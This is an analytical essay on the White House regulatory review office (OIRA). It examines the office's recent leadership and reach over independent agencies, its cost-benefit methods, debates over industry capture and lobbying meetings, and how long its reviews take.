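OIRA's leadership has been unsettled since 2025. Jeff Clark, a former Justice Department official, became acting administrator in March 2025. E&E News' *Meet the new White House reg boss* reports that Mark Paoletta, OMB's top lawyer, took over after Clark apparently reached the legal limit for an acting official. Clark stayed on in another senior post until March 2026 (Bravender, 2026, *Jeff Clark exits White House regs office*). In January 2026, the environmental law blog Legal Planet complained in *The Decline and Fall of the "Regulatory Czar"* that President Trump had nominated nobody for the permanent job and that OIRA had become a conduit between agencies and political staff.

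### Making budget staff easier to dismiss

Most career officials can appeal to an independent board if the government dismisses them. In October 2020, President Trump issued an order creating Schedule F, a category for career employees in policy jobs, who would lose that protection. OMB was the agency most eager to use it. The government's personnel office approved OMB's request to reclassify 415 employees, most of its staff, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, later found that none had been reclassified, according to longform.social. President Biden revoked the order in January 2021.

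Trump revived the category on his first day back in office in 2025, under the name Schedule Policy/Career, and the personnel office issued the detailed rule in February 2026. An order of June 3, 2026, moved about 8,000 employees into it. FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that about 97 percent of the positions are at GS-15, the top grade of the ordinary pay scale, or above. Most of the exceptions are at OMB, OIRA's parent agency, where the order reaches down to GS-13 and GS-14, the grades at which experienced analysts work.

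Scott Kupor, who heads the personnel office, argues that some career officials slow down policies they dislike because they know nothing will happen to them. The rule forbids using the new category for political discrimination or mass layoffs. Max Stier, who leads the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service, replies in FedScoop's *Roughly 50,000 could lose federal workforce protections under new OPM rule* that the government could still replace experts with political supporters. For OIRA, the risk is that analysts will have a reason to keep quiet when they find that the benefits of a favored rule, or the savings from a favored repeal, are exaggerated. The change is too recent for there to be evidence on whether this happens.

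The rule faces legal challenges, which the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) reviews. In October 2026, a federal judge in New York rejected the broader argument that civil service law unlawfully limits the president's power to fire people (Wagner, *'Article II' firings violate separation of powers, civil service law*, 2026). That separate case concerned dismissals that bypassed the law altogether, so it did not decide whether the new category is valid.

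### Reaching the independent agencies

Reagan and Clinton both exempted independent agencies from review, out of respect for the independence from the president that Congress had given them. This made it harder to coordinate rules across agencies. In the garden robot example, the US chemicals regulator would be the EPA, which had to send its significant rules to OIRA, and the product-safety regulator would be the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which did not. OIRA would have seen only one of the two rules, so it could not easily have compared the nozzle with the battery guard.

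On February 18, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14215, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). It extended review to independent agencies such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It exempted the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covered its supervision of banks. The order also let OMB restrict what independent agencies spend on particular activities, and it made the legal opinions of the president and attorney general binding on those agencies' staff.

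OIRA review is awkward for a commission whose members vote. *Path for FCC in the OIRA Review Process Seems Unclear and Cumbersome* (Communications Daily, May 2025) notes that commissioners sometimes edit a draft before adopting it, but nobody may change its substance after OIRA finishes. Clark's memo recommends a single vote at the end of the review. A commissioner who wanted a substantive change at that point would be asking colleagues to reopen an agreement with the White House.

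One weakness of the order was that presidents could dismiss most commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty, and refusing to send OIRA a draft might not have qualified. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court removed this obstacle in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It voted six to three to strike down the protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission and overrule *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent for such protections. The majority reasoned that an agency exercises the president's power when it makes binding rules, investigates and judges companies, or sues on the government's behalf, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Expands Presidential Control Over Independent Agencies* (2026). The dissenters warned that the ruling would give the president power over dozens of commissions. A commissioner who refuses OIRA review now risks dismissal, according to National Law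 Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026).

In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court treated the Federal Reserve as an exception because of its history as successor to the early national banks. Its governors can keep their protection against dismissal at will, and a president must give them notice and a chance to respond before removing them. Although the 2025 order requires the Fed to submit significant rules on bank supervision, the president therefore cannot dismiss a governor at will for refusing.

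The regulatory agenda that the White House published in early July 2026 showed the wider reach, covering dozens of formerly independent agencies. It listed 702 planned deregulatory actions, on top of 752 that agencies had completed since October, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. The administration projected savings of \$1.5 trillion, of which about \$1.3 trillion came from repealing the EPA's 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. Liberal groups objected that the total did not fully count what the public would lose.

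Many of these actions follow a 2025 order requiring agencies to repeal ten rules for each new one. In the 2025 fiscal year, OIRA counted 646 deregulatory actions against five regulatory ones, and savings of \$211.8 billion. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the \$211.8 Billion* (2026) examines how much of this was real deregulation and how much was housekeeping. New significant rules have become rarer even though OIRA now covers more agencies. Leahey (2026), in *Recent Rulemakings Reviewed*, counted 22 in October 2026, down from 41 in October 2024. The expansion has so far aligned agencies more closely with the president's program, but that does not mean they treat similar risks in the same way.

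### Common methods and uncommon numbers

OIRA's main tool for getting agencies to treat similar risks consistently is Circular A-4, its guide to cost-benefit analysis. The 2003 version directs agencies to compare alternatives, describe uncertainty and discount future effects at both 3 and 7 percent a year. The Biden administration rewrote the circular in 2023 and lowered the main discount rate to 2 percent. In *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (2023), former OIRA administrator Susan Dudley argued that other parts of the draft revision would too readily override states and individuals' own choices. The Trump administration restored the 2003 version in February 2025.

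These changes in the discount rate matter for slow-moving dangers. A benefit of \$100 million that arrives in 30 years is worth about \$55 million today at 2 percent, \$41 million at 3 percent and \$13 million at 7 percent. The ten-for-one policy adds another inconsistency, because OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192* uses only the 7 percent rate. It also counts costs and savings but not benefits, so a repeal can count as a saving even if the ordinary analysis shows that it does more harm than good.

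Circular A-4 never set a single value for a statistical life. The 2003 text noted that most studies put it between \$1 million and \$10 million, and left the choice to agencies. In February 2011, The New York Times reported that the EPA had recently used \$9.1 million, the FDA \$7.9 million and the Transportation Department about \$6 million. A rule that cost \$70 million and saved ten lives would have passed at the EPA and the FDA but failed at the Transportation Department. After three decades of central review, agencies still valued lives differently, although the gap was far smaller than the differences in cost per life saved that had alarmed Breyer. By the mid-2020s the Transportation and Health departments were both using about \$13 million. Their figures probably converged partly because economists at both departments were reading the same wage studies.

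OIRA had a more visible success with the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the damage done by one extra ton of carbon dioxide. In 2009 the Transportation Department used both \$2 and \$33 a ton in a single fuel economy rule, while the EPA had published preliminary estimates of \$40 and \$68. OMB and the president's Council of Economic Advisers then brought together about a dozen agencies and White House offices. The group ran three economic models of climate damage with shared assumptions and in February 2010 published a central value of \$21, which agencies began to use in their rules.

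The agreement depended on the president. Trump disbanded the group in 2017, and agencies switched to values of roughly \$1 to \$7, partly because they counted only damage inside the United States. Biden revived the group in 2021 with an interim value of \$51, and Trump disbanded it again in January 2025. A central body can make agencies agree within months, but this one also made them all change their estimates whenever the presidency changed party.

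### Whether review improves decisions

A 2003 GAO report was the most careful early attempt to measure OIRA's effect on individual rules. Its auditors studied 85 health, safety and environmental rules that OIRA had reviewed in the year to June 2002 and that had been changed, returned or withdrawn. By comparing drafts and correspondence in the agencies' files, they found that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85, most often rules from the EPA. Nearly all of these 25 cases involved the rule's costs or benefits, or the agency's estimates of them. The share for all reviewed rules must have been lower, since the auditors left out rules that had passed without change. The study does not show whether the changes improved the rules, and the auditors did not test whether they made agencies more consistent with one another.

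Robert Hahn and Patrick Dudley (2007) scored 74 regulatory analyses from the Reagan, first Bush and Clinton administrations against a checklist. More than 70 percent gave no figure for net benefits, which a reader would need to compare rules. Quality did not clearly improve from one administration to the next.

In *Has Economic Analysis Improved Regulatory Decisions?* (2008), Hahn and Paul Tetlock reviewed this kind of evidence together with case studies and estimates of how cost-effective rules had been over time. They concluded that the analyses often fell below basic standards of economic research and that there was little evidence they had substantially improved decisions. Stuart Shapiro and John Morrall, whose table Breyer drew on, found in 2012 that rules with fuller analyses did not have higher net benefits. The rules with the highest net benefits had attracted few public comments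 and had not been rushed out at the end of a presidency, which suggests that politics mattered more than analysis.

These studies can miss the bad ideas that an agency drops because it knows OIRA will ask for the numbers, since those ideas never appear in the data. In some cases, analysis plainly mattered. In 1985 the EPA's economists showed that the benefits of cutting lead in gasoline would far exceed the costs, and the agency reduced the limit from 1.1 grams a gallon to 0.1. Review may not need many such cases to be worthwhile. OIRA costs about \$16 million a year, and the 98 economically significant rules it reviewed in 2025 had a combined yearly effect of at least about \$10 billion, if each met the \$100 million threshold. Improving those rules by one-fifth of 1 percent would cover OIRA's budget, though not the larger sums that agencies spend on the analyses.

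### The rules that nobody writes

OIRA's review starts when an agency submits a draft. If the FDA had never looked at infant formula, OIRA would have had nothing to circulate and no analysis to check, and nobody would have had to explain why the FDA hadn't looked. The yearly plans and agendas don't fill this gap, because they list what agencies intend to do, which leaves out the dangers they are ignoring.

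Pildes and Sunstein wanted OIRA to compare risks across the government and direct agencies to the most serious ones. They noted that OMB's first major report on Clinton's order dealt almost entirely with internal procedure. The ten-for-one policy works against their goal, because an agency that discovers a new danger must also find ten existing rules to repeal.

OIRA does have one tool for addressing agency inaction, the prompt letter, in which it suggests a problem for an agency to take up. Graham introduced these letters in 2001. In one of the first, OIRA urged the FDA to finish a rule requiring food labels to list trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. The FDA did so in 2003, but it had already proposed the rule in 1999, so the letter revived a stalled project rather than uncovering a neglected risk. Later administrators seldom used the letters. Clark's memo still lists them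 among OIRA's powers, but an agency can decline to act on one without giving a reason.

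## Does industry capture the White House review office?

OIRA seldom asks why an agency has not acted, so it does little to counter companies that want agencies to do nothing. The law professors Michael Livermore and Richard Revesz see this as the biggest flaw in an office they otherwise defend as a protection against regulatory capture. Revesz had earlier co-written a leading argument that the office gives no such protection. He later ran it from 2023 to 2025.

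### Protection or conduit

Livermore and Revesz reject the two usual reasons for having the office, which are that it gives the president control over the agencies and that agencies regulate too much and need a check. In The Regulatory Review, they reply to the first that OIRA is not the president, and that its career analysts often end up supervising the president's own appointees. On the second, they think that agencies sometimes regulate too much and sometimes too little, and that a check on new rules makes under-regulation worse.

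Livermore and Revesz think the office can help prevent capture because of its broad remit, its consultation of other agencies, its use of cost-benefit analysis and its personnel. According to *Can Executive Review Help Prevent Capture?*, presidents have traditionally picked administrators who know regulation well but have few ties to interest groups, often from universities. Livermore and Revesz thought abandoning this tradition would harm a president. But after Trump returned to office in 2025, he filled the job with acting heads from inside the administration, with no obvious harm to himself.

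Bagley and Revesz disputed a different claim, that environmental and health groups capture agencies such as the EPA and push them to regulate too eagerly. They found little support for it in political science, where standard theories predict at least as readily that agencies will favor opponents of regulation. They argued that even if the EPA leans toward regulating, the Energy Department probably leans the other way, and a review that treats every new rule with suspicion corrects only the EPA's bias. They also saw no reason why an office close to the president would be immune to the problems that affect the agencies. In the 1980s critics were already calling OMB a "conduit" for industry.

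Bagley and Revesz complained that OIRA concentrated on cutting the cost of new rules, while it hardly reviewed repeals and ignored agencies' failures to act. They would have preferred it to harmonize the work of separate programs, and gave lead as an example. At the time, people could absorb lead from smelters, from peeling paint in public housing, and from cars, and separate programs dealt with each source. Only a body above those programs could judge where a dollar would prevent the most poisoning, or whether it would be better spent on another risk.

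The two arguments are compatible. Perhaps no single company finds it worthwhile to spend years building a relationship with OIRA, yet business as a whole still benefits from an office that spends its time on the costs of new rules.

### Reviewing what agencies ignore

To remedy the neglect of agency inaction, Livermore and Revesz (2013) proposed in *Regulatory Review, Capture, and Agency Inaction* that OIRA examine petitions that agencies had denied or left unanswered. Anyone in the United States may petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule. OIRA would learn from people outside government about dangers they had noticed, without becoming what Livermore and Revesz call, in The Regulatory Review, "a roving commission" that sets agencies' agendas.

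HuffPost's *Scrutinizing Inaction* gives the example of coal ash, the residue that power plants store in ponds and landfills. A petition asking the EPA to regulate it had been waiting since early 2004 when a dike failed at a power plant in Kingston, Tennessee, in December 2008, spilling ash over the surrounding land. If OIRA had been reviewing neglected petitions, the EPA would have had to act sooner, possibly in time to prevent the spill.

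The proposal might not help the people it is meant for. Walters (2019) traced every petition filed with three agencies from 2000 to 2016 and found that business interests may take part more than public interest groups and individuals do, but found little sign of outright capture. OIRA's new caseload could therefore include many requests from companies for weaker rules. OIRA would also review any rule that a successful petition produced. Steinzor (2012), a law professor who wants presidents to stop reviewing individual rules, analyzes at length the coal ash rule that the EPA later proposed.

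### Counting the visitors

Steinzor and two colleagues at the Center for Progressive Reform also counted who visits OIRA, using its records of 6,194 reviews and 1,080 meetings with outsiders from October 2001 to June 2011. They found 5,759 appearances at those meetings, counting repeat visits by the same person separately. Industry accounted for 65 percent of appearances and public interest groups for 12 percent, according to the Center's *New Report*. In 73 percent of the reviews that involved meetings, OIRA heard only from industry. The American Chemistry Council, a trade group, visited most often, but the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, came second (C&EN's *Lobbyists' Influence On Rules Tracked*).

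These figures can't show influence without a comparison, and one useful comparison is with the written comments that people send to the agencies. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on labor and transportation rules from 1994 to 2001. About 57 percent came from business interests and about 6 percent from public interest groups, a ratio of 9.5 to one. For OIRA's meetings, the Center for Progressive Reform's *OIRA's All-You-Can-Meet Policy in Practice* counts 3,763 industry appearances and 708 by public interest groups, a ratio of 5.3 to one. Industry's share was somewhat larger in the meetings than in the comments, but the public interest groups' share was twice as large.

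The comparison is rough, because the studies cover different years and agencies, and a company can send six people to one meeting but usually submits one comment. It still suggests that the imbalance at OIRA is about what one would expect in any forum where taking part requires time, money and lawyers. But an agency has to respond publicly to significant comments, while OIRA doesn't have to answer anything it hears in a meeting, and the counts don't reflect that difference.

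The Center also found that rules with meetings were 29 percent more likely to change during review than rules without them. Some of that gap has nothing to do with lobbying. EPA rules made up 11 percent of reviews but attracted 41 percent of meetings, and 84 percent of EPA rules changed, compared with 65 percent of other agencies' rules. If meetings had no effect and 41 percent of the rules with meetings came from the EPA, about 73 percent of rules with meetings would still have changed (0.41 × 84 + 0.59 × 65), compared with about 67 percent of rules without them, of which about 8 percent would be the EPA's. Rules with meetings would therefore be about 9 percent more likely to change.

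That accounts for about a third of the gap, but lobbied rules differ from the rest in ways other than the EPA's involvement. Stuart Shapiro, a former OIRA desk officer who co-wrote the 2012 study of regulatory analyses with Morrall, described others in *CPR Report on OIRA's Meetings Ignores Their Context*, published in The Regulatory Review. He wrote that expensive rules attract lobbyists and that OIRA always suggests more changes to expensive rules. He used the same reasoning to explain why OIRA changed 76 percent of rules under Obama and 64 percent under George W. Bush, saying that Obama had appointed strong public health advocates who proposed stricter rules.

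Attendance under Trump shows even more clearly why a headcount cannot establish capture. Brookings' *Regulatory lobbying has increased under the Trump administration* found that meetings rose from 2.2 a week in Obama's first year to 3.9 in Trump's, although OIRA had fewer rules to review. Meetings on Labor Department rules went from 2 to 31. Business still held most of the meetings, but on rules that repealed or delayed earlier ones, nonprofit groups held 1.2 meetings for every one held by business. Environmental groups came because they were losing, not because they had captured Trump's OIRA, and industry may often have come for the same reason under Obama.

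### Comparing drafts with final rules

To measure influence, researchers need to know what happened to the rules. Steven Croley made an early attempt in 2003, using records mostly from the 1990s. He found that most rules that attracted lobbying changed during review, but did not conclude that the lobbying caused the changes. Steven Balla and two colleagues (2011) likewise found little evidence that lobbying the office generally changes rules. Both studies relied on OIRA's own record of whether a rule had changed, which doesn't distinguish minor corrections from major changes.

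*Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee 2015) examined the 1,526 final rules that OIRA reviewed between January 2005 and June 2011, of which only 126 attracted lobbying during the review. For the lobbied rules, the study used plagiarism-detection software to compare the draft that the agency sent to OIRA with the rule it later published. The software measures the percentage of text that differs, ignoring small changes in punctuation and order. The median difference was 11 percent and the largest was 86 percent.

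Groups choose which rules to lobby, and may choose those that would have changed anyway. Haeder and Yackee therefore modeled that choice across all the rules, using features such as economic significance, then adjusted for it when estimating the effect of lobbying. They also controlled for the rule's length, the president in office, and how many times OIRA had already reviewed the rule. Looking only at the final stage was cautious, because by then the agency had responded to public comments and OIRA had usually had earlier chances to intervene.

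Each additional group that lobbied was associated with 0.6 percentage points more changed text, or about 12 points for 20 groups. The increase was about 2 points for each additional professional lobbying firm and 2.3 points for each meeting attended only by industry. The result for industry-only meetings was statistically significant, but the result for meetings attended only by public interest groups was not.

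The study is good evidence that a rule's text changes more when industry lobbies alone, but almost no evidence about whether OIRA treats industry and public interest groups differently. Its estimates don't support the common reading that OIRA listens to business and ignores everyone else. The estimate for public interest groups is larger than the one for industry, at 5 points per meeting, but it is very imprecise because these groups lobbied unopposed on only a handful of rules. The true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from a decrease of about 1 point to an increase of about 11, compared with a range of about 0.6 to 4 points for industry.

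The other big gap is that the software measures how much a rule changed but not in which direction, so removing a safety requirement gets the same score as adding one of equal length. Haeder and Yackee give two examples of successful lobbying, one by drug companies and one by a union. The drug companies lobbied over a Food and Drug Administration rule that would end an exemption for certain inhalers, and a widely used asthma drug gained an extra year before the rule took effect, as one of the lobbyists had asked. The union, which represents judges who hear Social Security cases, lobbied against limits on the judges' discretion. The final version of that rule dropped a minimum number of cases per year and turned a mandatory scheduling program into a three-year pilot.

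The study also does not identify who asked for a change. If formula makers lobbied OIRA on the infant formula rule while the Department of Agriculture asked for a longer transition, the final text might well allow one. The software would then find a change in a lobbied rule, even if the lobbying had made no difference. Haeder and Yackee acknowledge that the association they found may not be causal. Their best-fitting model accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in how much the rules changed.

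A better test would compare what lobbyists requested with what OIRA told the agency to do. The GAO tried this on a small scale in its 2003 report. For 7 of 11 rules, at least some of OMB's recommendations resembled those of outside parties, though the auditors did not conclude that the outsiders had caused them. The recommendations could be similar without any influence, since economists at OIRA and at a chemical company might independently conclude that a rule costs too much.

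### The open door

The meetings' most prominent defender is Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, overlapping with roughly the last two years of the period Haeder and Yackee studied. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA and the Public*, he agrees that well over half of the attendees at meetings on environmental rules represent industry. But he says the meetings seldom matter, because review depends on written comments and the views of other agencies. He went to many meetings and never heard anything he had not already read. A longtime OIRA official told Sunstein that he had never learned anything new at one either.

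Sunstein recalls a meeting in which an influential progressive urged him to go ahead with a rule. When Sunstein listed seven changes that the rule's opponents wanted and asked for the visitor's view, the visitor had no idea what he was talking about. Industry groups could be just as unhelpful. Several came in about one controversial rule simply to say that it was terrible and that OIRA should send it back.

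Sunstein concedes one danger, which he calls epistemic capture. Officials who hear mostly from one kind of person may come to see the world as that person does, even without being pressured. He doubts this happens at OIRA, for the same reason he thinks meetings seldom matter.

Sunstein's evidence is firsthand, but he is defending his own record. He tests only whether a meeting supplies new information, though he acknowledges that a meeting can also help by drawing attention to a particular provision. Haeder and Yackee think lobbying works mostly as a signal. When fifteen companies turn up to repeat their written comments, OIRA learns nothing new from the comments, but it learns from the turnout that the president will face trouble if the rule goes ahead. On this theory, OIRA should respond most when only one side lobbies, since it can then please one group without angering another.

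Shapiro defends as fair OIRA's policy of meeting anyone who asks, and he says nobody can name a public interest group that it turned away. Sally Katzen, Clinton's first OIRA administrator, has said she used to beg such groups to request meetings and got little response. Shapiro adds that any group able to write comments or join a lawsuit has the resources for a meeting.

The Center for Progressive Reform replies that no executive order requires OIRA to meet with everyone who asks, though a spokesman for the office had claimed one did. It recommended that OIRA stop meeting outsiders during review and rely on agency staff and the written record. The Center's later essay, *For Parents of Rape Survivors, OIRA's Open Door to Nowhere*, argues that equal access is of little use when the discussion is about costs and benefits. A trade association can bring an estimate of its compliance costs, while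 a survivor of abuse would have to put a price on preventing it. The essay makes a fair point that some groups find the office easier to talk to than others. But ending the meetings would leave outsiders with only the agency's comment process, where public interest groups make up a smaller share of participants than they do at OIRA.

### What the public can see

Most of what researchers know about these meetings comes from the disclosure rules in Clinton's 1993 order. Under Reagan, OMB officials could meet industry off the record, and the Justice Department raised little objection. Its *Contacts Between the Office of Management and Budget and Executive Agencies* concluded that OMB was free to contact agencies about their rules, and that agencies could hear views outside the usual comment process. Clinton's order made OIRA log its meetings with outsiders, and OIRA has put the log online since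 2001. In guidance issued under Administrator Revesz, OIRA (2023) reminded its staff that the order also requires them to disclose the subject of each meeting.

The log covers formal meetings much better than other contacts. *Greater Transparency Needed for Regulatory Review Meetings*, a comment by the watchdog group POGO on OIRA's 2019 guidance, notes that the guidance left out phone calls, emails and remarks made at the end of a meeting on another subject, and that nobody was responsible for enforcing it. From 2001 to 2013, OIRA disclosed 647 meetings on rules from three departments and agencies, but only 28 written comments from outsiders and nine substantive phone calls, according to Government Executive's *White House Regulatory Office Too Quiet About Its Activities, Study Finds*. People who asked for that many meetings probably made more than nine substantive calls, so some likely went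 unrecorded.

The larger gap in disclosure concerns what OIRA does after the meeting. The order requires OIRA to release the documents it exchanges with an agency, and requires the agency to identify the changes that OIRA suggested. The Center for Progressive Reform found that OIRA never complied, and that only the EPA did among agencies, in limited circumstances. Officials can also settle changes in "informal review", before the agency formally submits its draft. The Center complains that this exempts the exchange from disclosure, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. These changes would not appear in Haeder and Yackee's comparison either, because it starts from the submitted draft.

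The law professor Wendy Wagner (2015) found that in a number of cases OIRA suggested dozens of intricate changes, some of them to the agency's technical explanations. Most of the changes left no public trace, and OIRA almost never gave evidence for them. If an agency rewrites its account of a chemical's danger to satisfy a White House economist, readers of the final rule will take that account for the agency's scientific judgment. According to ProPublica, OIRA declines to say which White House advisers it consulted and did not respond to repeated requests for its employees' backgrounds.

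*Influenced or Influencer?* (Cattaneo, 2022), the most favorable recent assessment, reviews the empirical studies and the ways in which meetings might influence rules. Cattaneo found little evidence that outsiders improperly influence OIRA, and at least as much evidence that the meetings improve rulemaking. She also argues that OIRA discloses more than almost any agency, and calls the agencies "a patchwork of even-blacker boxes". She wanted President Biden to order agencies to match OIRA's standards. Murphy (2012) had similarly suggested that agencies promptly post any communication bearing on a possible rule, even before they announce that they are considering one.

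Cattaneo is right that a lobbyist who wants to avoid notice is better off going to the agency than to OIRA. Her main conclusion is harder to rely on, because OIRA does not release most of the records that could show influence. Her test for "improper" influence is also too narrow to rule out capture. She judges the meetings by the legal rules on off-the-record contact, which they easily satisfy, but capture as Carpenter and Moss define it can be entirely legal.

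Lobbyists can also bypass OIRA and lobby the president's closest advisers, who log much less about their meetings. In November 2026 the new chief of staff, Stephen Miller, began requiring White House staff to get a lawyer's approval before meeting registered lobbyists on the White House grounds, according to IANS's *White House tightens lobbyist meeting rules*. The memo went to the staff of the White House Office, which is separate from OMB, so it apparently does not affect OIRA's meetings. It doesn't mention meetings elsewhere or people who influence policy without registering as lobbyists. Lobbyists told Barnes and Gangitano, in *K Street's big eyeroll to Stephen Miller*, that staff would meet them in nearby clubs and restaurants instead. One lobbyist recalled that meetings moved to a coffee shop across the street when the Obama administration began publishing its visitor logs.

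### The president's wishes and industry's

Capture requires that industry acted to bring about a shift in policy and that the shift went against the public interest. When a president promises voters fewer regulations and the president's staff then weakens a rule, the president has kept a promise. Even if industry welcomes the change, that does not make it capture. Capture is hard to identify, though, because a rule weakened for the president's reasons looks just like one weakened for a lobbyist's.

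Haeder and Yackee's later work tests whether OIRA simply enforces the president's preferences. If it did, Bush's staff should have concentrated on rules from liberal agencies and Obama's on rules from conservative ones. In The Regulatory Review's *OIRA's Impact on Rulemaking*, they report that under both presidents OIRA was more likely to change rules from liberal agencies such as the EPA, and changed them more heavily. They found no sign that it intervened more when the president and the agency disagreed politically. This counts against the idea that OIRA merely transmits the president's wishes, and it fits Bagley and Revesz's picture of an office with a standing bias against regulation. But business influence would produce the same pattern, and Shapiro would also expect it if liberal agencies write costlier rules that any careful reviewer would question.

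These statistics stop in 2011. Since 2025 the president's control over OIRA has been much more open. In an October 2025 memo the acting administrator, Jeff Clark, complained that slow rulemaking burdened "this Administration's agenda" (The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025). The memo set short target times for reviewing repeals, normally 28 days and sometimes 14. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push To Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) describes an EPA proposal on PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, that the law firm expected to loosen the rules. OIRA finished its review early and canceled, without warning, several meetings that outsiders had requested.

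This weakens the arguments defending the office more than any attendance figure does. An open-door policy is little use to a group whose meeting OIRA cancels. Arnold & Porter also expects other agencies to have less time to object, and their objections were one of the safeguards that Livermore and Revesz relied on. An industry that captures an agency may want it to repeal a rule that protects the public, so an office meant to prevent capture should examine repeals at least as closely as new rules, but under the 2025 memo OIRA usually examines repeals faster.

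Industry may also need OIRA less than it used to. The Campaign Legal Center's *Former Lobbyists Now Have Unlimited Access to Lead the Agencies They Lobbied* (2026) describes how people who used to represent industries now run the agencies that regulate them. Its examples include Wayne Palmer, who worked for a minerals trade group when the Biden administration limited silica dust in mines, and who now leads the mine safety agency. Under Trump the agency paused enforcement of the limit and chose not to defend it in court. A president is entitled to appoint someone who shares his views on regulation, so this too could be political control. OIRA's meeting log does not record influence through appointments, whether it is capture or political control.

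Capture would be easier to recognize if a rule moved toward an industry and away from the president's declared policy. Calley Means, a former adviser to health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., made an accusation of this kind in November 2026. He said that the president's previous chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had bent to corporate interests on toxic chemicals and flavored vapes, and that three lobbying firms had obstructed changes Kennedy wanted. A spokesperson for Wiles called the accusations "provably false", and one of the firms called them baseless. The accusations concern the president's senior staff, not OIRA, and there is no published record of drafts or meetings that outsiders could use to check them.

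## How long White House review takes

A government website logs the day each OIRA review of a draft rule begins and ends, so outsiders can see how long the review took, though they can see few of the changes OIRA made. These dates are the best available measure of the time a central body adds to regulation, but they leave out whatever happens before the agency formally submits the draft.

### The 90-day clock and the ways around it

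Clinton's 1993 order gives OIRA 90 days to review a draft, or 45 if it has reviewed the same material before and nothing important has changed. The director of OMB can extend the review once, by up to 30 days. The order also mentions extensions at the agency head's request but does not specify their length. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) reads the two extension provisions together as setting a limit of 120 days. OIRA and the agencies have treated them as separate, and some drafts have stayed at OIRA for years.

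An agency's request for more time is not always its own idea, since an agency that has finished a rule seldom wants to wait. Lisa Heinzerling, who worked at the EPA early in the Obama administration, has described OIRA calling the agency and asking it to request an extension. Formally, an agency may publish its rule if the review period ends and OIRA has not returned the draft, but the president can dismiss an agency head who publishes it.

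No time limit applies to informal reviews, which take place before an agency submits its draft. Officials have used them since the early 1980s, mainly to coordinate schedules. The Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse* reports that by 2013 they often lasted many months or even years.

The White House can also tell an agency not to submit a draft. The Japan Times' *White House delayed rules before election* (2013), which carries a Washington Post investigation, reports that some officials had orders to hold drafts back for up to a year so that nothing controversial would appear before the 2012 election. A former official quoted by Common Dreams (2013) said that only the EPA's two top leaders could request a major rule that year, and that one of them discussed such rules almost every week with Cass Sunstein, then head of OIRA.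 The administration said its approach matched its predecessors'. Several former officials disagreed and called the motive clearly political, according to CBS News' *W.H. delayed Obamacare, EPA rules till after 2012 election*.

### Sixteen days or ninety-one

Christopher DeMuth and Douglas Ginsburg, who had both run OIRA under Reagan, wrote in *White House Review of Agency Rulemaking* (1986) that the average review took 16 days. That same year, however, a federal judge found an average delay of 91 days for environmental rules with legal deadlines.

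The judge's figure comes from *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), decided by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Congress had told the EPA to issue standards for certain underground hazardous waste tanks by March 1, 1985. The EPA was already late when OMB began reviewing its proposal on March 4. Under Reagan's order, OMB had 60 days to review a proposed major rule, 30 for a final major rule and 10 for any other rule, but it could extend any review indefinitely. The tank standards were not major, so the EPA expected an answer in 10 days, but OMB took 100.

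The EPA and OMB spent most of that time disagreeing about policy. The EPA wanted tanks that would contain every leak, while OMB wanted to prevent only the leaks that a risk analysis showed to be dangerous. Some OMB staff thought the office should not be dictating such choices. The Environmental Defense Fund sued on May 30, and OMB cleared the proposal on June 12.

The judge declared that OMB could not use its review to delay rules under that hazardous waste law past a congressional deadline. But he refused to ban OMB from reviewing the tank standards, because he thought a ban would intrude too far on discussions within the executive branch. A later decision, summarized in Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA*, likewise held that White House review did not excuse the EPA for missing a Clean Air Act deadline.

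The 16-day and 91-day averages can both be right because they describe different rules. The plaintiffs showed that the EPA sent OMB 169 rules with deadlines and that OMB extended its review 86 times. The delays totaled a little over 311 weeks, or about 2,180 days. Dividing that by 91 gives about 24 rules, so the 91-day average apparently covers a small group of badly delayed rules, not all 169. It also appears to count only the delay, while DeMuth and Ginsburg averaged the full length of every review.

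The average review time for all rules can be short even when major rules take much longer, because most reviews concern minor rules. In GAO's *Regulatory Review* (1989), 1,005 of the 1,044 reviews counted for 1989 were of nonmajor rules. If 95 of every 100 rules took 12 days and the other five took 91, the average would be 16 days, even though the five might be the ones that mattered most. An average for all rules can also make it hard to see a change in review times for major rules. Between 1986 and 1989, GAO's figures for reviews of final major rules rose from 30 days to 60, while those for nonmajor rules stayed at about 27.

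### The slowdown of 2012 and 2013

Clinton's order removed most minor rules from review. OIRA completed 2,167 reviews in 1993 and 831 in 1994. The table uses yearly figures that Crews compiled from the government's website.

| Year | Reviews completed | Average days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 831 | 31 |
| 2000 | 582 | 62 |
| 2011 | 740 | 58 |
| 2012 | 424 | 79 |
| 2013 | 418 | 137 |
| 2014 | 452 | 127 |
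| 2015 | 415 | 88 |
| 2021 | 503 | 59 |
| 2024 | 554 | 81 |
| 2025 | 449 | 78 |

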